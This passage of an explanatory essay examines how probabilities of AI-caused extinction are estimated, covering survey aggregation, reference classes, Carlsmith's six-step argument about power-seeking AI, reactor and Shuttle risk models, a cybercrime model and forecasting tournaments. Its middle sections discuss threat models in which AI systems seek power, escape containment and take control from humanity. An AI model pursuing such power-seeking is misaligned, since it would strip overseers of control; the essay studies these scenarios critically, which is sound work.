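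The 2023 data have the same difficulty. Respondents who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" about the question gave a median of 9%, against 5% for those who had thought little. Thinking about the danger may make people see how large it is, or people who feel it is large may spend more time thinking about it. One table in the preprint suggests a much wider gap, with 71% of those who had thought more giving over 10% to an extremely bad outcome, against 34% of the others. But another table gives a median of 5% for that outcome among people who had thought more, which means at most half of them answered above 10%. Unless the tables define the group differently, one of them contains an error.

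### One number from many

Anyone who wants a single figure from a survey has to choose a rule for combining the answers, and that choice can greatly change the result. Suppose five researchers put the chance of extinction at 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 20% and 90%. The mean of their answers is 23% and the median is 5%.

Forecasters also use the geometric mean of odds. To calculate it, you first turn each probability into odds by dividing it by its complement, so 20% becomes 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 and 90% becomes 0.9/0.1 = 9. You multiply the five odds together, take the fifth root and turn the result back into a probability:

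(0.001 × 0.0101 × 0.0526 × 0.25 × 9)^(1/5) ≈ 0.065, and 0.065/1.065 ≈ 6%

The rules also react differently when somebody with an extreme view becomes more extreme.

| Rule | Original answers | If the 90% becomes 99% | If the 0.1% becomes 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 23.2% | 25.0% | 23.2% |
| Median | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 6.1% | 9.6% | 2.5% |

The mean is right for a listener who thinks that one of the five researchers has the correct probability but has no idea which. Each answer, such as 90% or 20%, then has a one-in-five chance of being correct, and the average of the five is 23%. The mean's Brier score is also never worse than the average of the five researchers' scores, whatever happens. If humanity survives, the mean scores 0.054 and the researchers average 0.171. If it doesn't, the mean scores 0.590 and the researchers average 0.706.

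But high estimates strongly affect the mean. The researcher at 90% accounts for 18 of its 23 percentage points, while the one at 0.1% could drop to 0.001% and hardly change it.

The median protects against people like that, and against respondents who type 90 for 9 or answer as a joke. Half the group is at or above it and half at or below, so it describes ordinary opinion fairly well. But it ignores how far the other answers are from it, and would still be 5% if the two highest answers were 6% and 7%.

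The median answers of a group also may not form a coherent set of probabilities, even when each person's answers do. The academics in the 2023 survey each divided 100% among five kinds of outcome, from extremely good to extremely bad. Their median answers, in that order, were 10%, 25%, 20%, 15% and 5%, which add up to only 75%.

With the geometric mean of odds, a move from 1% to 0.1% matters about as much as a move from 90% to 99%, because each changes the odds by a factor of about ten. This suits people who think of evidence as multiplying the odds, as in Bayes' rule. Suppose all five researchers learn something that they agree is ten times more likely if AI is going to kill everyone than if it isn't. You get 40% whether they update before you pool their answers or you pool first and then update the result.

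With the mean, it matters whether you average before or after updating on the evidence. If the researchers update first, their mean is 43%, but if you update their old mean of 23%, you get 75%. A defender of the mean can explain the difference by pointing out that the evidence was more likely on the pessimist's view than on the others', so someone unsure which of the five is right should now trust him more than before. Averaging the new numbers with equal weights ignores that change in trust, which updating the old mean takes into account.

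The geometric mean of odds is impractical for surveys that include answers of 0% or 100%. A single 0% makes the product zero, whatever the other answers are, and 100% has infinite odds. Kauk reports that researchers' answers in 2023 ranged from 0% to 100%, so this average can't be calculated without first changing the extreme answers. The result would differ noticeably depending on whether 0% was changed to 0.1% or 0.0001%.

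Analysts have to make even more such decisions when they combine forecasts of dates. They have to fit a curve to the few points each respondent gives and then combine the curves, and both steps require judgement (Adamczewski, 2024, *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*).

For extinction, it is best to publish the full spread of answers, which runs from zero to near certainty. If there is room for only one figure, the median is a sensible summary of what researchers think. The mean is more useful to someone who has to make a decision and can't tell which researchers to believe, because a 90% answer matters to that decision even if only a few researchers give it.

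### Errors in common

Averages of many rough guesses are sometimes very accurate. Grace and colleagues mention this in defence of their survey, but leave open whether it applies there. Averaging works when people make different mistakes. If one person guesses too high and another too low for unrelated reasons, their errors partly cancel.

But if a hundred passengers set their watches by a station clock that is ten minutes slow, the average of their watches will also be ten minutes slow. Asking a thousand more passengers would make the average more precise, but it would still be ten minutes slow.

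The general case has a simple formula. Suppose each person's guess is typically off by σ, and the correlation between any two people's errors is ρ, where 0 means that the errors have nothing to do with one another and 1 means that they are identical. The typical error of the average of n guesses is

σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

In 2023, 1,321 people answered the question in its general wording. If each was typically off by 20 percentage points and their errors were independent, their average would be off by about half a point. If their errors had a correlation of only 0.25 with each other, the average would be off by about 10 points, making it about as accurate as the average of four people with independent errors. Even a million respondents wouldn't bring the error below 10 points.

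Nobody knows the real correlation between researchers' errors about extinction, but it is unlikely to be small. Researchers read many of the same papers and saw ChatGPT and GPT-4 appear in the same few months. None of them has seen an AI system more capable than people in every respect, so if such systems behave in a way that nobody expects, nearly all the researchers will be wrong in the same direction.

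A margin of error doesn't account for this problem. For the general wording, the margin calculated from the spread of the answers is about 1.2 percentage points either side of the mean. This margin describes how well the survey measured the average opinion of people like the respondents. Grace and colleagues make the same distinction about their forecast of when machines will outperform people at every task. The band around the average was narrower in 2023 than in 2022 because more people had answered, not because their predictions had moved closer together.

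A study by Kauk, a psychologist at the University of Jena, is an extreme example of answers that agree closely but are not independent. He gave the 2023 survey's question, in its general wording, to 241 large language models (the kind of AI system behind chatbots) from 33 developers. He asked each model five times at every setting for how long it reasons. Each answer had to include a probability, a 90% confidence range, the most likely cause and a short explanation.

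The models' median was 10%, and the middle 90% of their estimates lay between 3.5% and 15.8%. The researchers' answers varied five times as much. Someone who treated the models as 241 independent experts would conclude that their average, 10.2%, was accurate to within about 0.6 percentage points.

Kauk thinks the models' answers are probably not independent judgments. They plausibly reflect both an average of what people have written about the risk, including published surveys of experts, and the training companies use to make their models behave as intended. The models referred to surveys, experts, forecasters or the like in 18% of their explanations. They can't simply have copied the 2023 median, which was 5%. But developers train their models on much the same text, so the models can easily give the same number without each reaching it independently. Newer models also agreed more closely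 than older ones did, as one would expect if they shared more training data.

Some of his findings fit that explanation less well. More expensive models, which are usually more capable, gave higher estimates, from about 7% for the cheapest to 13% for the most expensive. Kauk raises the possibility that models are starting to have some knowledge of their own abilities, and that the better ones use it. He doesn't claim to have shown this, and price is only a rough guide to capability. Longer reasoning hardly changed the estimates, though it raised the upper end of the models' ranges. He suggests testing whether models still give similar estimates when developers leave published figures out of the training data. If they didn't, their agreement would come from repeating what people had already said.

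People copy published numbers too. A researcher who has read that her colleagues' median is 5% may be inclined to say 5% herself, and that answer then counts toward the next survey's median. Grace notes that her surveys have received much public attention. To reduce this effect, a survey could ask respondents which published estimates they remember and compare the answers of those who remember none with everyone else's.

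### What researchers' opinions are evidence of

A survey can measure fairly well what AI researchers believe about extinction without establishing how likely extinction is. Polls of voters are evidence about who will win an election because voters decide the result. Researchers' opinions may influence how careful companies are, but whether advanced AI can be controlled doesn't depend on the median answer in 2024. To infer the likelihood of extinction from their answers, you need some reason to think that researchers are good at judging this kind of question.

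AI researchers' beliefs are still worth knowing. AI Impacts points out that people have often claimed that nobody who works in AI is worried about existential risk, which would be reassuring if it were true. Thousands of survey answers show that it is false. Even if the respondents were far more worried than the researchers who didn't respond, hundreds of published AI researchers gave at least a 10% chance to extinction or something comparably bad. It is unclear how many of them had literal extinction in mind, and Grace thinks extinction may account for only a small share of the probability.

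The surveys also make it hard to infer from that worry which policy researchers would favor. When asked what speed of AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, 34% of the 2024 respondents chose faster than at present, 34% chose slower, and 29% chose the present speed. Portfolio mentions another study, of more than 4,000 AI researchers, in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern in an open-ended answer. Someone can give extinction a 10% probability and still name misinformation as their main concern because misinformation is already a problem.

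Grace sees little reason to think the forecasts are highly reliable, and would rather people respond to them with urgent, more dedicated analysis than act on the exact figures. But she argues that governments have to guess how dangerous a technology is when they decide whether to speed it up or regulate it. Where no trustworthy model exists, she prefers the guesses of many fairly well-informed people to the unstated guess of whichever official has to decide. That is reasonable as long as the official remembers that rewording the question can move the median from 5% to 10%.

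## Deriving a number from past cases and from models

Insurers estimate the risk of a crash by counting past crashes, not by asking drivers how likely they think they are to crash. When a machine has no record of failures, an engineer can test its parts separately and calculate how often the whole machine should fail. People have tried both methods for extinction, and either would be better than asking AI researchers for their impressions, if it worked.

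### Counting disasters that never happened

Suppose a surgeon has performed a new operation 300 times and no patient has died. This record limits how high the risk of death can plausibly be, though it doesn't show that the risk is zero. If each operation carried a 1% risk, the chance of 300 survivals would be 0.99^300, or about 5%. Any higher risk would make the record even less likely, so statisticians give 1% as the 95% upper bound. In general, if an event hasn't happened in n independent trials, the 95% upper bound on its probability per trial is about 3/n. This is called the rule of three. The 3 comes from solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 for p, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

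Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Toby Ord and Michael Bonsall applied similar reasoning to humanity in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (2019). Our species has survived for at least 200,000 years, so the rule of three limits the yearly risk of extinction to about 1 in 67,000, or 0.15% per century. They used other cut-offs and concluded that the yearly risk from natural causes is probably below 1 in 87,000 and almost certainly below 1 in 14,000. Humanity would have had a 10% chance of lasting this long at the first rate, and less than a one-in-a-million chance at the second.

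The low figures also agree with the lifespans of mammal species, which typically last roughly a million years. We could have observed those species dying out sooner. This makes it less important that anyone who looks at humanity's own record is bound to find that humanity has survived, however dangerous the past was.

The bound covers volcanoes, asteroids and natural diseases because our ancestors lived with those for all 200,000 years. None of those years included superintelligent AI, so n = 0 and the rule of three gives no bound. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall say their result offers no such guarantee for dangers our ancestors never faced.

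Counting from a later date doesn't help. Humanity has survived nearly four years since the release of ChatGPT, which puts the upper limit on the risk over the next ten years at over 99.9%. Counting from 1956, when AI became a field of research, lowers the limit to 35%. Both calculations also assume a constant yearly risk, which Hubinger would probably reject, as would an optimist who expects safety methods to improve.

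### Choosing what to count

A reference class is the set of past cases from which a forecaster takes a frequency for a new case. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI extinction has no reference class because it is "an event like no other". They concede that this is a matter of degree and that no reference class is ever clearly correct. For example, an insurer can compare a driver with others in the same city, of the same age or with the same car. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that the insurer's estimate might vary by 20% depending on the data it uses, which an insurer can tolerate.

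The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who studies forecasting, defends the use of reference classes even for events that seem unique. No country had left the eurozone when people began to ask whether Greece would, but a forecaster could group a Greek exit with failed negotiations, withdrawals from international agreements or forced changes of currency. If every forecast requires choosing a reference class, a critic can't reject forecasts of AI extinction merely because they require it too.

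That reply is correct, but it doesn't make every choice equally harmless. One can test a choice by seeing how far the answer moves when a sensible person picks a different class:

- If extinction from AI is like the extinction of a mammal species, which lasts perhaps a million years, the risk is about 0.01% per century.
- If AI is one more invention, and people have made at least 3,000 important ones without killing everyone, the rule of three limits its risk to 0.1%.
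- If AI is like the arrival of a more capable species, the nearest cases are the other kinds of human, such as the Neanderthals, who were alive when our ancestors spread out of Africa. None of them is alive now, which suggests a risk near 100%, although archaeologists dispute how far our ancestors were to blame.

The choice of class changes the answer by a factor of ten thousand here, compared with a fifth for the insurer. Narayanan and Kapoor are therefore right that past cases don't give us a number here. Averaging the three classes doesn't help, because we have no basis for weighting them.

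Having plenty of data on smaller disasters doesn't solve the problem either. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal tried extrapolating from terrorist attacks. Researchers had listed more than 13,000 attacks over fifty years and found that the number of deaths follows a power law, in which attacks become rarer at a steady rate as they become deadlier. Titotal extended the line to the whole human population and got a 3 in a billion chance that terrorists will cause extinction in the next fifty years.

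He advises readers not to take the result very seriously. The data cover about three powers of ten, from small attacks to ones with thousands of deaths, and the estimate extends the line over another seven. If the true relationship curves down slightly, the answer could be 1,000 times too high. The exponent that sets the line's steepness also varied between 1.5 and 3 over the period, and over seven powers of ten, a change of 1 in the exponent changes the answer by a factor of ten million. The same exercise for deaths caused by AI would be based on far fewer deaths, and it would describe present systems, which are not the ones that worry people.

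There are no past AI takeovers to count, but forecasters can still use past cases to help answer smaller questions, such as how often governments have agreed to restrict a profitable technology, or how often companies have released products they had been warned were unsafe. To use such counts, a forecaster has to break extinction down into steps.

### Six steps to a catastrophe

The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith did this while working for Open Philanthropy, a foundation that has funded much research on AI risk. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) considers AI systems that make and carry out plans, understand what gaining power would let them do, and outperform the best people at tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy or persuasion. He then lists six claims about the period up to 2070 and gives each a credence, assuming the earlier ones are true.

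| Claim | Credence, given the claims above it | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% |
| Some systems in use seek power in unintended ways and together do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
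| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| The loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The result is a probability of about 5% for an existential catastrophe, not for extinction, which would require a seventh step.

Every number Carlsmith multiplies is his opinion, not an observed frequency. His 65% for the first claim draws on other people's research into the pace of AI progress, and he supports most of the others with many pages of argument. He writes that the claims are too imprecise for the kind of forecasting a prediction market would need, and he gives numbers mainly because "significant risk" would be less informative.

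Small changes in the inputs can change the product a lot. Lowering all six credences by 10 percentage points reduces it to 1.6%, while raising them all by 10 points, with the last capped at 100%, increases it to 12.7%. Few people could say whether their credence in the third claim was really 40% and not 50%. When Carlsmith tried his own low and high values, his results ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and he admits that his central estimate moves between 1% and 10% depending on his mood.

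In May 2022 he announced that his estimate had risen above 10%, but he didn't publish new values for the six claims. Raising the third and fifth credences from 40% to 56% would have been enough to pass 10%, but so would many other changes. Readers therefore can't tell which of his beliefs had changed, although showing this is one of the main purposes of splitting an estimate into steps.

### Where his reviewers disagreed

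Open Philanthropy asked other people for reviews of the report, and Carlsmith's *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2021) links to twelve of them. The philosopher David Thorstad's estimate was 0.00002%, while Soares gave more than 77%, nearly four million times as much. Good Judgment, a forecasting company, later put the same questions to 21 superforecasters, people with top records in scored forecasting tournaments.

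Comparing the steps clarifies some of the disagreements. Ben Garfinkel studies how governments should handle AI, and Daniel Kokotajlo is known for forecasting very fast AI progress.

| Claim | Garfinkel | Carlsmith | Kokotajlo | Superforecasters (medians) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible and affordable by 2070 | 30% | 65% | 77% | 80% |
| Strong incentives | 80% | 80% | 90% | 90% |
| Safe systems much harder to build | 15% | 40% | 75% | 58% |
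| Over $1 trillion of damage | 50% | 65% | 90% | 25% |
| Humanity loses power | 30% | 40% | 95% | 5% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 75% | 95% | 98% | 40% |
| Product of the six | 0.4% | 5.1% | 44% | 0.2% |
| Overall estimate given | 0.4% | 5% | 65% | 1% |

Kokotajlo's product, 44%, is more than 100 times Garfinkel's, 0.4%, although they differ by at most a factor of five on any single claim. Their moderate disagreements all point the same way, so multiplying the estimates produces a large gap. Two people who compared only the final figures would probably think that one of them had missed something obvious.

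The superforecasters are more pessimistic than Carlsmith about the first three claims, but their overall estimate is lower because they think people would probably contain a misbehaving system before it did so much damage, and almost certainly before it took over. This disagreement is about institutions and how much a clever system could do against opposition. They also doubt that a permanent loss of human power would ruin the future. That is largely an ethical question, and a good record in forecasting elections or wars doesn't make anyone an authority on it.

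### Whether splitting makes the answer too low

Critics of Carlsmith's method often mention a mistake by the forecaster Nate Silver. As titotal recounts, Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination in August 2015. He had divided the campaign into six stages and given Trump a 50% chance of surviving each one, which multiplies to about 1.6%. Trump won the nomination, and Silver later acknowledged that his estimate had been far too low.

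The likely error was to treat the stages as independent. Suppose Trump was equally likely to be a strong candidate, with a 95% chance of surviving each stage, or a weak one, with a 5% chance. His chance of surviving the first stage is then 50%, as Silver thought. But if he survives it, he is almost certainly strong, so his chance at the second stage is about 90%. His chance of surviving all six is 37%.

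Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this kind of error the multiple stage fallacy. Carlsmith's method avoids it in principle, because each of his credences assumes that the earlier claims are true, but people may find it hard to reason from those assumptions. To answer the fifth question, you have to imagine a world where AI systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage, and where companies and governments therefore failed to act on any earlier warnings. Someone who still has today's world in mind will trust those institutions too much and give too low a number.

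People also dislike giving very high probabilities. Someone who never goes above 90% can't give more than 35% to an event she has divided into ten steps, even if she is nearly certain of each one. Carlsmith acknowledges both problems. He tried to guard against them by rewriting the argument with three claims, to which he gave 65%, 35% and 20%, whose product is also about 5%. But he deliberately made the two versions agree, so the shorter one provides little independent support.

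Carlsmith's figure also leaves out catastrophes that skip a step. Somebody might build a dangerous system out of curiosity rather than a strong incentive, or a system that lacks one of the three properties might still seek power. Carlsmith would add only a percentage point or two for such cases, but Kokotajlo's overall estimate was 21 points above the product of his six answers.

Soares objects that Carlsmith lists what has to go wrong for humanity to lose power, when he should list what has to go right for it to survive. Suppose survival requires six things, such as a working safety method and a willingness by every leading company to use it, and a cautious person gives each an 80% chance. Multiplied together, these give humanity a 26% chance of surviving, so her reluctance to go above 80% now makes the risk look larger, at 74%. The choice between the two lists should depend on whether disaster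 requires a series of failures or just one, which is much of what the two men disagree about.

Counting steps is still reasonable. Titotal points out that an event that needs several things to happen is less likely than one that needs only one of them, and that a forecaster who forgot this would have overrated Herman Cain, who briefly led the Republican polls for the 2012 election and then dropped out. A forecaster who gives a direct estimate can also overlook a necessary step without anybody noticing. It seems best to ask for both a direct estimate and a probability for each step. If someone's steps multiply to 5% but her direct estimate is 25%, she has to change one of them or explain what the steps left out.

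### Spreading out the uncertainty

A credence of 40% for one of Carlsmith's claims doesn't show how unsure people are about it. *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an entry in a charitable foundation's essay contest, tried to keep that uncertainty in the calculation. It surveyed 42 people from online communities interested in AI risk, using a modified version of Carlsmith's questions. This version had no 2070 deadline and assumed that someone builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly whatever people can. Multiplying the group's average answers gave 18.7%. Asked for the overall risk directly, the same people gave 23.2% on average, so splitting the question up changed their estimate only modestly.

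He then had a computer pick one respondent's answer to each question at random, multiply the six answers and repeat the process 5,000 times. About half of the results were below 3%. He summarised the results with the geometric mean of odds, one of the rules for pooling survey answers, and got 1.6%.

The results are often low because a high answer can't make up for a low one. If the computer draws 60% four times and then 10%, the product is 1.3%, and drawing 100% next leaves it at 1.3%. When people disagree widely about each step, most combinations include at least one answer low enough to make the product small, while a few combinations of high answers give a very large risk.

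The essay is right about this pattern, but 1.6% is too low to be a sensible credence. In about 5% of the 5,000 results, the risk was at least 50%. If each result describes a world we might be living in, those worlds alone contribute at least 5% × 50% = 2.5% to the overall risk, which is more than 1.6%.

A simpler case shows what went wrong. Suppose you toss a coin to choose between two urns of 1,000 balls, one with a single black ball and the other with 300, and then draw a ball. If you did this many times, you would draw a black ball about 15% of the time, the ordinary mean of 0.1% and 30%. The geometric mean of the odds gives 2%, and anyone who bet at those odds would soon lose money. A reader who worked for the foundation behind the contest took the ordinary mean of the simulated results and got just under 10%. This is lower than 18.7% because the essay had also used odds to average the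 answers to each question, which raised several of those averages.

The essay's author replied that he cared less about the average than about the spread. If there is a good chance that the danger is tiny and a small chance that it is enormous, he would rather find out which is true than prepare for something in between. That is reasonable if the spread reflects something researchers can discover, such as how hard it is to control AI. But some of the spread may reflect different guesses about what companies will do, and companies can still change their plans, as the critic who proposed the ordinary mean also pointed out. The survey results can't be used to separate these two kinds of uncertainty.

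Drawing each answer from a different person causes another problem, which the essay acknowledges. Suppose there are only two questions and two respondents, a pessimist who answers 90% to both and an optimist who answers 10% to both. Multiplying each person's own answers gives 81% and 1%, with a mean of 41%. If the computer mixes their answers, half of the results are 9%, which neither of them believes, and the mean falls to 25%. Mixing would be right only if whatever makes one step likely had nothing to do with the next step, and Silver's mistake shows how large an error that assumption can cause.

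### When the model itself is wrong

So far the uncertainty has been about the numbers that go into a model. The model may also leave out something important or contain a plain mistake. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg wrote about this possibility in *Probing the Improbable* (2010), with the Large Hadron Collider as their main example. Physicists had argued that the machine had almost no chance of destroying the Earth. Ord and his co-authors asked how much such an argument can reassure us, given that arguments are sometimes faulty. Their formula is

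P(disaster) = P(disaster if the argument is sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster if it is faulty) × P(faulty)

Suppose engineers calculate a one-in-a-million risk. You think there is a 1% chance that their model is faulty, in which case the risk would be 1%. The total risk is then 0.000001 × 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.01, or about one in ten thousand. That is about a hundred times what the engineers calculated, and nearly all of it comes from the chance that they made a mistake. Even if they refined the model until it gave one in a billion, your total would hardly change.

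This formula is easy to abuse. If a proof that a bridge is safe contains a mistake, you are back to what you believed about the bridge before you saw the proof. If you already put the chance of collapse at one in a million, because thousands of similar bridges are standing, the possibility of a faulty proof doesn't raise your estimate above that. For an unfamiliar danger, a number like the 1% in the example usually comes from judgment.

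The same reasoning limits high estimates. Yampolskiy's 99.99% leaves a 1 in 10,000 chance that humanity survives. He must therefore be at least 99.99% sure that his argument contains no error that would let humanity survive, and very few arguments about the future of a technology deserve such confidence.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue more generally that no model can estimate the chance that it is wrong, or how large the risk would be if it were. They agree that forecasters should allow for these possibilities, but conclude that the final estimate must then be a guess, however good the model is. This seems right for a single model of something new. But if engineers have used a type of model many times, one can check how often its answers turned out to be wrong.

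### Reactors and Space Shuttles

In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the Reactor Safety Study, led by MIT engineer Norman Rasmussen. The team studied commercial water-cooled reactors, none of which had melted down, so they calculated the risk from failures of individual parts. They drew branching diagrams that started with a possible failure, such as a broken pipe, and showed what would follow if each safety system worked or didn't. They estimated a probability for each branch, using records of pumps and valves where they had them, and multiplied the probabilities along each path. The study estimated the chance of a reactor's core melting at about 1 in 20,000 per year of operation.

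Such a calculation can go badly wrong if one event disables several safety systems. If a pipe breaks once in 1,000 years and the emergency cooling fails one time in 100, multiplying gives about once in 100,000 years for both. But a fire may damage the pipe's controls and the cooling together. In March 1975, a worker checking for air leaks with a candle at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama set fire to the insulation around electrical cables, and the fire disabled several safety systems.

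The commission later asked a group under the physicist Harold Lewis to review the study. In 1978 the group praised the method as an advance but said it could not tell whether the probabilities were too high or too low. It was sure that the study had greatly understated how uncertain the probabilities were. In January 1979 the commission withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary, which many people had read as proof that reactors were safe. Two months later, part of a reactor's core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania.

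Commercial water-cooled reactors in the United States had by then run for roughly 450 reactor-years, so the 1 in 20,000 figure implied about a 2% chance of a core melt in that time. One accident can't prove the figure wrong, and the two reactors the study examined differed in design from the one at Three Mile Island. The study's defenders also pointed out, correctly, that it had identified small leaks and operators' errors as major sources of danger, and the accident at Three Mile Island involved a small leak that operators misunderstood. The model was more useful for identifying sources of danger than for estimating the probability of an accident.

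The Space Shuttle provides a clearer test because it flew many times. The physicist Richard Feynman served on the commission that investigated the loss of Challenger in 1986. He found that working engineers at NASA put the chance of losing a Shuttle on a flight at around 1 in 100, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. Feynman remarked that the managers' figure meant one could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

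The fleet flew 135 missions and lost two Shuttles, Challenger and, in 2003, Columbia, which is a rate of 1 in 68. The chance of losing at least two would have been 39% if the true risk per mission had been 1 in 100, and about one in a million if it had been 1 in 100,000.

Counting past failures would have given a much better estimate than the managers' own. Feynman reported that a safety officer had studied nearly 2,900 earlier rocket flights and found that 121 had failed, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought that 1 in 50 was fairer for mature rockets, and that great care might bring the risk a little below 1 in 100. The Shuttle was a new kind of vehicle, so other rockets were an imperfect reference class, but they were similar enough to rule out the managers' figure of 1 in 100,000.

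These cases give some reason to distrust very small calculated risks. They don't show that the risk from AI is large, because in both cases the number that looked too low came from people with an interest in running the machine, while some people who publish high estimates for AI have spent their careers warning about it. The engineers also had advantages that nobody has with superintelligence. They had drawings of the machine, could test its valves and seals, and knew what would count as a failure.

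### A model of cybercrime

In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) apply the engineers' methods to a narrower danger from AI. They estimate how much extra damage criminals and hostile states can do when AI helps them attack computers. For each of nine kinds of attack, they base the yearly damage on the number of attackers, how often each one tries, how likely an attempt is to succeed and how much a successful attack costs the victim.

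Suppose that without AI, 200 attackers each make five attempts a year, 2% of attempts succeed, and each success causes $1 million in damage. The yearly damage is 200 × 5 × 0.02 × $1 million = $20 million. If AI raises these numbers to 300 attackers, eight attempts, a 3% success rate and $1.2 million, the yearly damage is about $86 million. None of the four numbers rises by more than 60%, but the total is over four times as large.

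Murray and colleagues join the factors in a Bayesian network, a diagram in which the probability of each item depends on the items that lead into it. For example, an attack succeeds only if the attacker gets into the system and then runs a program there. The researchers enter a range for each factor instead of a single number, and a computer draws from these ranges many times to produce a range for the total. In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI systems of the time increased the estimated damage.

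The parts of the model differ greatly in how much measurement they contain.

| Part of the model | Where it comes from | Measured or judged? |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems' scores on two sets of hacking tasks | Tests that others can repeat | Measured |
| Damage without AI | Data on past attacks, case studies and an expert's corrections | Partly measured |
| Choice of scenarios and factors | The team, with four security experts | Judged |
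| How much a given score helps an attacker | Nine experts for one scenario, simulated experts for the scaled-up estimates | Judged |
| Range for the total | Repeated random draws | Calculated from the parts above |

Everything the model implies about AI depends on the fourth row. Researchers can measure a system's score on a test, but nobody has measured how many more companies a criminal can rob when his AI system scores 60% instead of 30%. The nine experts answered such questions, discussed their disagreements and answered again. Some were much surer of their answers than others. They disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about the chance that an attempt succeeds. Their answers also spread out further as the test tasks became harder, so the experts agreed least about the most capable systems.

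To cover more ground, the team also had a large language model play various experts. The simulated experts gave probabilities similar to those from the human experts, but their estimates of quantities were often much lower, and they were more confident. That confidence deserves little weight, because Kauk's study of extinction estimates found that language models can agree closely without having reached their answers independently. One human expert reviewed the simulated answers to catch implausible ones, which is a weaker check than comparing them with what criminals do.

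Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions for now. They publish them so that other experts can say which ones they would change, much as Carlsmith did. But insurers and police forces keep records of the losses cybercrime causes every year. If the model predicted that damage from one kind of attack would quadruple and it only doubled, investigators could find out whether the model had overestimated the number of attackers or their rate of success, and the next version could replace that opinion with a count. No comparable records exist for Carlsmith's fifth claim, that AI systems which have done a trillion dollars of damage will go on to take power from humanity.

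## Testing forecasters when the outcome cannot be scored

Researchers can test a model of cybercrime against crime statistics within a few years. If a forecast of extinction comes true, nobody will be left to score it, and if it doesn't, the forecast is almost as hard to judge. Suppose a pessimist gives extinction by 2036 a probability of 1% and an optimist gives it one in a million. The pessimist then expects survival with 99% probability and the optimist with nearly 100%, so survival is only 1.01 times more likely on the optimist's view. If people are still alive in 2036, someone who had trusted the two equally should raise the probability that the optimist was right from 50% to only 50.25%.

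Researchers usually test forecasters on questions that do get answers, and hope that those who do well also judge the risk of extinction better. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) point out in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that forecasters learn only slowly whether they were right, and that it is hard to find near-term events that can stand in for the long-run ones. Later that year, Tetlock helped to organise the largest such test so far.

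### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve forecasts, held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. The participants were 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other dangers. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes how they first made forecasts alone, then argued in online groups made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. The organisers later merged each group of superforecasters with a group of experts, and the participants argued again and submitted new forecasts.

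The organisers couldn't pay anyone for being right about 2100. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, participants earned bonuses for writing persuasive explanations and for predicting other participants' forecasts. They gave these probabilities that AI would cause human extinction by 2100:

| Group | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
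|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | Close to 0% | 0.38% | 1% |

The experts' median estimate is about eight times the superforecasters', and at least three-quarters of the superforecasters were less worried than the median expert. The organisers reported that few participants changed their minds over months of argument, even among the most active, although they could earn money by persuading others. Narayanan and Kapoor read the participants' explanations and found no quantitative models behind the estimates, only speculation that anyone might offer. One idea was that AI might cool the planet to make computers run faster and accidentally wipe out humanity.

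The Forecasting Research Institute then brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI, and reported the findings in *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%. Together they looked for questions with near-term answers that would bring their forecasts closer. One of the best questions they found would close only about 1 point of the roughly 20-point gap. Much of the disagreement came from broader views about how the world works, so both groups expected to disagree almost as much after learning the answer.

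### How their short-term forecasts turned out

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compares the forecasts with those answers. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and both groups did much better than educated members of the public. These results don't support Narayanan and Kapoor's 2024 recommendation to give more weight to the superforecasters' estimates of extinction than to the experts'. They made it because past research had found that specialists forecast worse.

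The experts did better than the superforecasters on AI. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The experts had given this a probability of 8.6%, and the superforecasters 2.3%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the two groups on this and three other measures of AI progress. Across the four, the experts gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6%, and the superforecasters 9.7%.

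If the four results were independent, we could multiply the probabilities, and the evidence would favour the experts by a factor of about 65. But all four reflect the same rapid improvement in language models. If we count them as a single surprise, the factor is only about 2.5.

The surprise was also about how fast AI would improve, which is only part of what the two groups disagree about. The superforecasters who reviewed Carlsmith's argument mainly doubted that capable systems would escape control and take over, and a mathematics competition doesn't test whether they would.

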